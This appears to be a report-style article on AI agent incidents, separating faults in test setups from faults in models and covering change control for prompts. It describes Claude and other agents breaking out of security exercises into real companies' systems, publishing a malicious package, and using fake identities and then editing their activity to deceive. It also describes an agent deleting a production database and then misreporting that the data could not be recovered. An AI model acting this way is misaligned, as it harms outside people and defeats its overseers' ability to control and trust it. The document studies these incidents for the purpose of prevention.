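A false statement in the prompt can outweigh a lot of evidence. Suppose a model, based on its prompt, assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, then encounters something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, which is still a 91% chance. A second independent clue of the same strength lowers the chance to about 50%, and a third to 9%. Language models don't do this calculation, but it gives a rough standard for judging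 them. A model should reject the prompt's claim after a long series of odd details, but not after just one. In security tests, each clue is weaker evidence because engineers try to make the simulated systems look real.

### Irregular's open test environment

Irregular, a security company, tests AI models for their developers before release. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises are meant to measure what the model could do for a real attacker, so developers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in their public products. The test's safety then depends heavily on keeping the model inside an isolated network.

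In 2026 some of Irregular's exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how Claude models got out of the exercises and broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, all before Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. In an incident at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed that month, by contrast, isolation was in place, and OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to defeat it.

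| Claude model | Runs | What preceded the intrusion | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally cut off its target, and the command for giving up failed | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model could not find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and in one run deleted a user's account |
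| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems |

Irregular's engineers invented the name of the company that Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they normally check such names against existing companies and websites, but they missed this one because the real domain was not widely known. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target before it found the real company's web application. The model wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, then downloaded the users' email addresses and kept looking for the flag.

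Opus 4.7 took the matching name and the open connection as signs that the company was part of the exercise. Both came from mistakes in the setup, so the inference was understandable. But neither showed that the company had agreed to be attacked, and the model did not check. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Setup instructions for the fictional company's employees named a package that did not exist, so Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. The model spent most of the run trying to register an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and at one point tried unsuccessfully to get money for a phone number it needed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security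 firms that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. But one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The false statement in the prompt is a fair excuse for making this kind of mistake early on, but a much weaker one more than a thousand actions later, when the model had encountered one real service after another. In a later reassessment, Anthropic partly blamed the model's own biased reasoning and recklessness.

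Two of the incidents involved further faults in the setup. The research model's target was configured to run for only 24 hours, so it disappeared while the model was still working, which made the task impossible. The early version of Opus 4.6 gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried seven more times during the run.

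A working way to quit might have prevented both intrusions. When the research model's target disappeared in the original run, the model went looking for other targets. It stopped only after it recognized the name of a real company that it had already broken into. Anthropic later reran the model from the point where the target disappeared, with instructions that allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up within four turns every time.

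In three of the four incidents, the model left the exercise after failing to complete the task inside it. The exception was Mythos 5, which reached the internet within about 30 actions. An open connection can go unnoticed for a long time if models have no reason to use it, which may be why Irregular found that the problem usually appeared hundreds of turns into a run.

### Who set what in Irregular's tests

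None of the companies involved has named the setting that left the network open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner and wrote that neither side had known about the open connection. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. According to CyberScoop, Irregular acknowledged that it had provided the access "unintentionally". It also argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. A company that runs tests both with and without internet access needs a clear record of which tests should have it. Irregular has since promised to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that its earlier records were not clear enough.

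The two companies describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the model received the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Both statements can be true, because giving an agent an address to start from doesn't forbid it to go elsewhere. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

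OpenAI's models got out of the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that Irregular had notified it of the problem on July 29. These models had also been told they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

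According to Irregular, models from several of its customers attacked the same domain. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI systems had created. Models from different developers, with different training, therefore made the same mistake in the same faulty environment, which is good evidence that the environment contributed heavily.

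Most runs stayed inside the simulation, so the environment did not make an attack inevitable. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That count of simulations may include runs with no open connection, so the rate among runs with one could be higher. Even a rate this low matters because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of at least one intrusion.

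People chose or overlooked the open connection, the company's name, the false statement in the prompt, the missing limits, the 24-hour shutdown and the broken command for quitting. The models looked beyond the assigned target, treated what they found as permissible to attack and, in most cases, continued after signs that it was real. A closed network would have made this behavior harmless, at least to outsiders. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but later judged the models more harshly.

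### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 during a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff wanted the agents to have the same resources as a capable human attacker, including the ability to download tools. They also had the developers' security filters turned off. They tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs and found that agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs.

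In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. An agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

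These agents were not told anything false about the internet. OpenAI says AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The prompt did not explain what the agents were allowed to do with their internet access. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which gives examples of missing instructions, such as to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) and to take care around real humans. Human attackers routinely use social engineering, so an agent told to act as a security expert could have assumed it was allowed.

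Some of AISI's task prompts were also wrong. They led the agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it, although a solution within that scope existed. This resembles the dead ends in Irregular's tests, where the target had vanished or the model had failed to break in. AISI does not consider the faulty prompts a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

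Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). If the two models were equally prone to such behavior and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least 9 of the 10 affected runs only about 2% of the time. However, the runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. Sol, for example, used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The comparison would also be unfair if one model had received more of the faulty prompts than the other.

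AISI's test weakens the idea that Irregular's incidents happened only because the models had false information about the internet. Agents with accurate information went out of bounds in 8% of AISI's runs, far more often than in Irregular's simulations. The tasks and the mix of models differed too much to isolate the prompt's effect, but the rates suggest that an accurate prompt is not enough to keep agents in bounds. A list of forbidden systems did not keep AISI's agents away from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, even though one agent apparently recognized it as the "real GitHub", according to a passage quoted by Schneier on Security. AISI cannot yet say how well the agents understood that they were affecting real people, and describes its findings so far as mixed.

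The faulty prompts were clearly misconfigurations, because AISI did not intend them. AISI chose to allow open internet access, so that access counts as a misconfiguration only if the choice was an error. AISI came close to saying it was. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

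### Deleted data at Replit

An agent can cause similar trouble in ordinary customer use, outside any test of its hacking skills. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that offers AI coding tools and hosts the applications built with them. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this should never have been possible.

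Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as text in the conversation. The agent ran a destructive command despite the ban, and the command worked because nothing separated the agent's workspace from the live data. In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores the same instruction can destroy only a development copy.

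### Amazon's Kiro and a misconfigured role

Amazon gave a more defensive account of a December 2025 disruption at AWS, its cloud division. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

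Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company objects even to the word "outage".

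Amazon is probably right about the role, since an account without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it, whether a person or an agent was using it. But the agent may also have been a cause. If the newspaper's sources are correct, the disruption required both a role that was too broad and a decision to delete the environment, and in its statement Amazon neither confirms nor disputes that the agent made that decision. An engineer with the same role might have tried a smaller repair first.

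Kiro's decision may also have been less strange than it sounds. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because that can be quicker than finding the fault, but doing the same to an environment that customers are using is a serious mistake. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Kiro had the information to tell the difference, so it is also unclear how much its judgment was to blame.

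Amazon responded by adding mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so before December at least some of that access must have been possible without a second person's approval. One of the sources quoted by TechRadar said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention".

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an office assistant, wrote answers using emails that customers had configured it to ignore. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that keeps labeled material out of certain tools. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the problem on January 21. In an advisory dated February 3, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items in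 the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

The bug did not affect other folders, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot presumably received incoming emails too, because replies in the Sent folder usually contain the messages they answer.

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". This is easier to accept for the access controls than for the policies, because users saw summaries of emails they had written and could already open. But the customers' policies were supposed to restrict Copilot more tightly than the person using it, and for two folders they did not. A company might want that restriction because it has promised a client not to process certain documents with AI, and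 summarizing them with Copilot would break that promise even if nobody else read the summary.

According to Microsoft's description, the customers' settings were correct but the program failed to apply them, which makes this a software bug. Fox News quotes the company as saying it deployed a "configuration update" to fix the problem, but that does not prove a setting was the cause, because engineers can work around faulty code by changing a setting. There is also no sign that the model made a bad choice. It summarized what the surrounding software gave it, as it was designed to do, and a more cautious model would probably have done the same.

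### Granting only the access a task needs

Security engineers call the standard precaution least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. For an agent, this might mean a separate account with fewer permissions than its user has, read-only access unless the work requires changes, and a short list of network addresses the agent can reach. The operator can also describe these limits in the prompt, but they apply even if the description is wrong or the agent disregards it.

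The principle of least privilege is harder to follow for agents than for ordinary programs. A program that sends invoices needs the same few permissions every day, and an engineer can list them in advance. People use agents for work whose steps nobody has planned, so the operator has to guess what access they will need. If the guess is too narrow, the agent stops halfway and somebody has to step in. Letting the agent use an engineer's account is easier, but that account typically has permissions for every task the engineer might face in a year.

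Internet access is harder to restrict in security tests because they need to be realistic. Irregular argues that a simulated attack loses its value without internet access, since real attackers have it. This argument has some merit, but it does not justify unrestricted access. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and a local copy of the usual software collections would have met much of that need. AISI is now adding controls to its simulated networks that can allow some connections and block others. All its other evaluations already had such controls.

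Least privilege cannot prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent that deletes old records needs permission to delete records, and it may delete the wrong ones. Operators can require a person to approve such actions, as Amazon now does for access to production. The reviewer needs to know where the command will run as well as what it does, because deleting and recreating an environment can be sensible in one place but cause a 13-hour interruption in another.

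## Telling a configuration fault from a model fault

After an incident, the operator has to decide whether to correct a setting, retrain the model, or do both. The most direct way to find out which is needed is to change one thing at a time and run the system again.

### Two tests

To test the configuration, engineers keep the same model and correct the suspect setting. If the misbehavior stops, the wrong setting was necessary for it. To test the model, they keep the wrong setting and swap in another model. If the two models misbehave at different rates, the model contributed.

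| | Models misbehave at similar rates under the wrong setting | Models misbehave at different rates under the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the setting stops the misbehavior | The setting caused it, and none of the other models would have avoided it | The setting and the model both contributed |
| Correcting the setting does not stop it | The cause is another setting, or a weakness that all the models share | The cause is mainly the model |

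The length limit in Claude Code's prompt was mainly a configuration fault, since it lowered the scores of both models Anthropic tested by the same 3%. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was mainly a model fault, because the error was in training.

Configuration faults and model faults often contribute to the same incident. Suppose one model attacks outside systems in 80 of 100 runs when the network is open, a more cautious model does so in 30, and neither can when the network is closed. Closing the network would prevent all 80 attacks (100%), and switching to the cautious model would prevent 50 of them (63%). These shares add up to more than 100% because the two changes would prevent many of the same attacks. A company that blames the configuration can be right even if its model was also at fault.

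Whether the fault lies in the configuration or the model also depends on whether engineers count the attempted attack or only the resulting harm. The open network was necessary for the harm but perhaps not for the attempt, since an agent on a closed network may still attempt an attack that can't reach anyone.

Rare failures are hard to test by rerunning simulations from the start. Irregular estimated that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. To be 95% confident that a repair had brought the rate below that level, engineers would need about 30,000 runs without an incident. They can use less compute by taking the record of a run that went wrong, editing it just before the harmful step, and letting the model continue from there many times. Anthropic calls this resampling and used it heavily in its investigation.

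### Anthropic's changing explanation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic called the Irregular incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to think real systems were simulated. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal. The newest of the three models then known to be involved, an internal research model, had also stopped on its own after recognizing a real company.

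Anthropic took a middle position a month later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also acknowledged that the test setup had contributed.

Anthropic published the full reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on September 9, 2026. It called the same two faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

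By then, its researchers had read the reasoning the models wrote before each action, interrupted copies of the runs to ask questions, resampled from edited records, and examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

### Giving the same models better information

The resampling experiments were limited configuration tests. They left the simulated network open and changed only the information the model had about it.

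| Claude model | What the researchers added | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
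| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

Mythos 5 responded to the signs of a real system in its reasoning but not in its actions. The table's figures are for the point where it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. There, the added signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

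Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It assumed it had permission. When asked, it claimed to be authorized 75% of the time, but when the researchers asked who had authorized it, it answered every time that nobody had. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If that was the sample size, a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce a result of 0%.

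Clear instructions therefore worked much better than clues, which supports Anthropic's original view that a statement of scope would have helped. But the instructions' effect on Mythos 5 faded within three turns, and the original run lasted more than 1,800 actions. A statement of scope at the start of the prompt might have kept the model from leaving the exercise, but it would have been a weak safeguard once the model was on the internet.

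Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the original run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the prompt included a statement that there was no internet access. The model was right to give that statement some weight, but should have given it less as contrary evidence accumulated.

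The model became more certain as the run went on. When researchers interrupted it shortly after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

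The study of internal activations was less conclusive. One tool translates activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, but for 44 of them the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool can fabricate content, and Anthropic treats its translations as weak evidence that the model had unexpressed doubts.

The experiments also undermined Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July. When researchers replayed the research model from the moment it recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had only a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic could not tell whether the chances were independent, and if they were not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

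AISI ran similar experiments on its own July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the harness's summary of the model's earlier work so that it contained up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 usually answered when asked that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

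A summary is an unusual place for such an order, so a model might reasonably give it less weight than an instruction in the prompt. But the 16 statements almost completely corrected the model's information about its target, so a lack of information is a poor explanation of the attack in AISI's incident.

### Giving other models the same situation

Anthropic researchers gave nine models the same record of Mythos 5's run, up to the point where it committed to its plan, and counted how often each model held back on the next turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 100% for Opus 5, another later model.

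The models ranked differently in other situations. Once the research model had begun to attack its target's neighbors, the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did. A model that is cautious about publishing malware may be careless about unfamiliar machines on a network, so one comparison cannot show that it is safer in general. The replays also lasted only one turn and made each model continue work that another had begun.

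To avoid that problem, Anthropic built a simulated replica in which each model started from the beginning. The model could only solve its task by going outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. The rates for five older or smaller models ranged from 12% to 39%.

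Since every model had an impossible task and a way out of the exercise, the gap between them is good evidence that Mythos 5's own tendencies contributed. The percentages are less reliable. The program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, where that belief would be wrong.

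AISI's larger evaluation produced a similar order but very different rates. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's replica | Attempted delivery of malicious code in AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
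| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

AISI counted only the last step of an attack, while Anthropic counted several kinds of harm, including some that can come earlier. This probably explains part of the difference, but a change from 33% to 0.3% shows how strongly such results depend on the design of the test. The finding that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models is firmer, since two organizations reached it with different scenarios.

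A low rate doesn't always mean good judgment. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, such as difficulty getting an account, rather than harm or scope. It might attack if the task were easier. The newer Claude models often suspected they were in a test of their alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend) and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore could not confidently attribute the newer models' lower rates to better alignment.

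### Causes in training

The clearest test for a model fault compares two versions of one model that differ only in part of their training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of exercises in respecting limits, including tasks that legitimate obstacles made impossible, where the model earned a reward only by giving up. In simulated scenarios, this version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

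Before finishing Mythos 5, Anthropic made early versions of a few such exercises and trained one candidate model with them and one without. It released the one trained without them, which its staff found much more usable, although it had done slightly worse on alignment evaluations. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. The released model had also been trained not to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, which could have made it less likely to check whether it had permission, so comparing the two candidates does not isolate the effect of the exercises.

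Faulty settings in training can also become faults in the model. During a freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration, and ways to earn rewards by cheating. To test the effects of such environments, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments where cheating was possible. That version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. An operator cannot undo this kind of misconfiguration by restoring an old setting, because its effects are in the weights.

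### Disagreement over the Irregular incidents

The experiments indicate that both the setting and the model contributed to the Irregular incidents. Anthropic still believes that none of them would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That conclusion does not depend on the experiments, because the models used an open connection and did not have to break out. But isolation also has to hold against deliberate attempts to escape. In another set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to leave its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

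The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argued that the incidents were a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because one partner had built all the tests. The shared supplier makes the environment a likely cause, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than other models in the same replica.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the summer's incidents as one kind of failure. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin pointed out that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had been connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. In Martin's view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring them. This is compatible with both of Anthropic's explanations,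 because monitoring could have stopped a run whether a wrong setting or a reckless model caused the problem.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) could not attribute AISI's incident to an accidental connection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", while AISI admitted that its own "specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. Each organization thus acknowledged a fault in the part it controlled, which is more persuasive than blaming the other would have been. AISI (2026) also maintains that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

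Both organizations have a stake in how these events are judged. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says a fuller outside investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. With that access, outsiders could carry out both tests themselves and try to trace the behavior to particular training runs.

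Anthropic agreed in September to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings by mid-November. Its earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited. It relied solely on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

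### xAI's and Amazon's explanations

After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed retired instructions that a code update had put back into the prompt, and said the cause was independent of the underlying model. When xAI deleted the instructions in a test, it found that the abuse stopped in simulated threads. If that result is right, the instructions were necessary for the abuse, at least in combination with the rest of the prompt.

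xAI's statement does not describe a model test. One would give other models the same instructions and the same threads and count how many praised Hitler. If most of them were merely rude, Grok's training had contributed. The fact that xAI had not changed the weights that night explains why they did not trigger the abuse, but not why Grok responded to an order to be blunt and match a thread's tone by recommending camps. News reports that some Nazi references came without prompting from users, and Musk's own complaint about "garbage" in the trained model, are reasons to suspect a contribution from the weights.

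Amazon attributed the December 2025 AWS disruption to misconfigured access controls, "not AI", after its coding agent Kiro reportedly chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Configuration was a cause, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion. Amazon is also right that any developer tool or manual change could have done the same, but that doesn't show how often it would happen. To rule out a fault in the agent, Amazon would have to give several engineers and other agents the same problem to fix and the same permissions, and find that they deleted the environment about as often as Kiro.

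The *Financial Times* source who called such outages foreseeable also said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. The source was blaming the lack of an approval step, another configuration choice, as much as the agent. Amazon later required peer review, which suggests that it saw some merit in this criticism.

Outsiders can't settle either case because they lack the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reports rely largely on public information, which excludes an agent's reasoning and other sensitive material. xAI and Amazon presumably have the inputs their systems received and could replay them with other models.

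### Wrong diagnoses in both directions

Companies have good reasons to prefer a configuration error as the explanation. They can correct a setting within hours and declare the incident over, while a fault in the weights remains in a product they are still selling, and retraining is slow and expensive. A setting may also be the responsibility of a supplier, a customer or a single employee. Amazon attributed the fault to the engineers who used Kiro, a product it sells to others, when it cited "user error".

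These incentives justify asking for a model test, but they do not make the explanation false. Anthropic revised its account against its own interest within six weeks and published the transcript of its worst case. It still benefits from one finding in the new account, that its newer models behave better. AISI's evaluation supports the direction of that change but not the stated cause.

The opposite error is to blame a model for a configuration fault. Azure's outdated software cut gpt-oss-120b's score on a mathematics exam from 28 correct answers to 24. A buyer who compared the lower score with a rival model's 26 would have rejected the stronger model.

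A careless model test can produce the same mistake. Kimi K2 made few valid tool calls on vLLM because vLLM dropped an option that the model's chat template needed. A model with a different template could have worked perfectly on the same server. An engineer who swapped in that model would have seen a large difference in failure rates and concluded that Kimi was bad at using tools, when the problem was a mismatch between Kimi and the software.

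Before replacing a suspect model, engineers should run it on a reference setup, such as its developer's own service, and compare the answers. If the model works well there, replacing it leaves the faulty server in use, and the next model that needs the same configuration option will fail too.

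## Reviewing and authorising changes to prompts and settings

To correct a faulty setting, an operator has to change the live product again, and a hurried correction can make things worse, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. Software companies reduce this danger with change control, a procedure that determines who may change a live system, who must approve the change, and what record to keep.

### A controlled change, step by step

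Suppose an engineer wants to add the sentence "Do not discuss competitors' prices" to the system prompt of a shop's chatbot. The prompt is kept under version control, and the engineer edits a copy, so the live chatbot still uses the old one. If the new sentence later causes trouble, the shop can look up the exact text that was in use on any day and restore an earlier version. Parameters, routing rules, permissions and feature flags also need version control, because a fault in one of them can't be traced through the prompt's history.

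The prompt file has a named owner who knows why each line is there. If someone proposes a line barring the chatbot from discussing competitors' prices, the owner might point out that another line tells it to match a competitor's lower price, which it can't do without discussing that price. When nobody owns a file, contradictions like this build up, and no one feels entitled to delete anything.

The engineer also records the purpose of the change, perhaps that the chatbot had been quoting outdated prices. The reviewer can then judge whether the sentence achieves that purpose, and a later engineer whether the shop still needs it. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from Codex's instructions for the model GPT-5.5 that banned talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Someone preparing Codex for the next model could not tell from that line whether it was safe to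 delete. A notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about a suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026 is easier to maintain because it includes the reason it is needed. The suspension happened after the training data ended, so Claude knows of it only from the notice. Engineers can remove the notice once a model has learned about the suspension in training.

A second person then approves or rejects the change. This catches mistakes that the author is likely to miss, especially when a new sentence could affect conversations it wasn't meant for. It also prevents one employee from changing the product alone. It offers much less protection against an order from the head of the company, whom a reviewer may not feel free to refuse.

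People can skip approval unless the release system enforces it. The system should install a new version only if someone other than the author has approved that exact text and the approval is on record. Any later edit should void the approval. No employee or automated account should be able to change the live product any other way. In the Amazon Q case, the intruder used a build service's credential to get malicious code into the repository without needing anyone's approval.

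The release system also logs who wrote each change, who approved it, and when it reached which servers. The people who make changes must not be able to edit the log. It settles disputes about responsibility and shows engineers which changes to investigate when complaints begin, but someone has to consult it. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff did not at first link a surge of complaints to a load-balancing change made the same day.

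Some faults need to be fixed before anyone can review the change. When Grok told users in February 2025 that Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI patched the prompt before it knew the cause. An emergency route lets the engineer on duty make such a change immediately and alerts colleagues, who review it within a day or so. If there is no official route, people under pressure find unofficial ones. The later review is needed because a temporary patch can otherwise remain for years. If nobody reviews the change in time, the system should raise an alarm but leave the change in place, since withdrawing it automatically could bring back the original fault.

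### A rule that xAI did not enforce

Fortune (2025) reported that an employee changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. By May xAI had a rule against this, but in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat about Grok's "white genocide" replies, the company wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

If an employee could put text into the live prompt without approval, the release system was not enforcing the approval rule. The employee may have been able to edit the live prompt directly, an administrator may have switched the check off, or a reviewer may have approved one text while the employee installed another. Each calls for a different repair, and xAI has not said which happened. The company promised further checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", but outsiders cannot confirm that it kept this promise.

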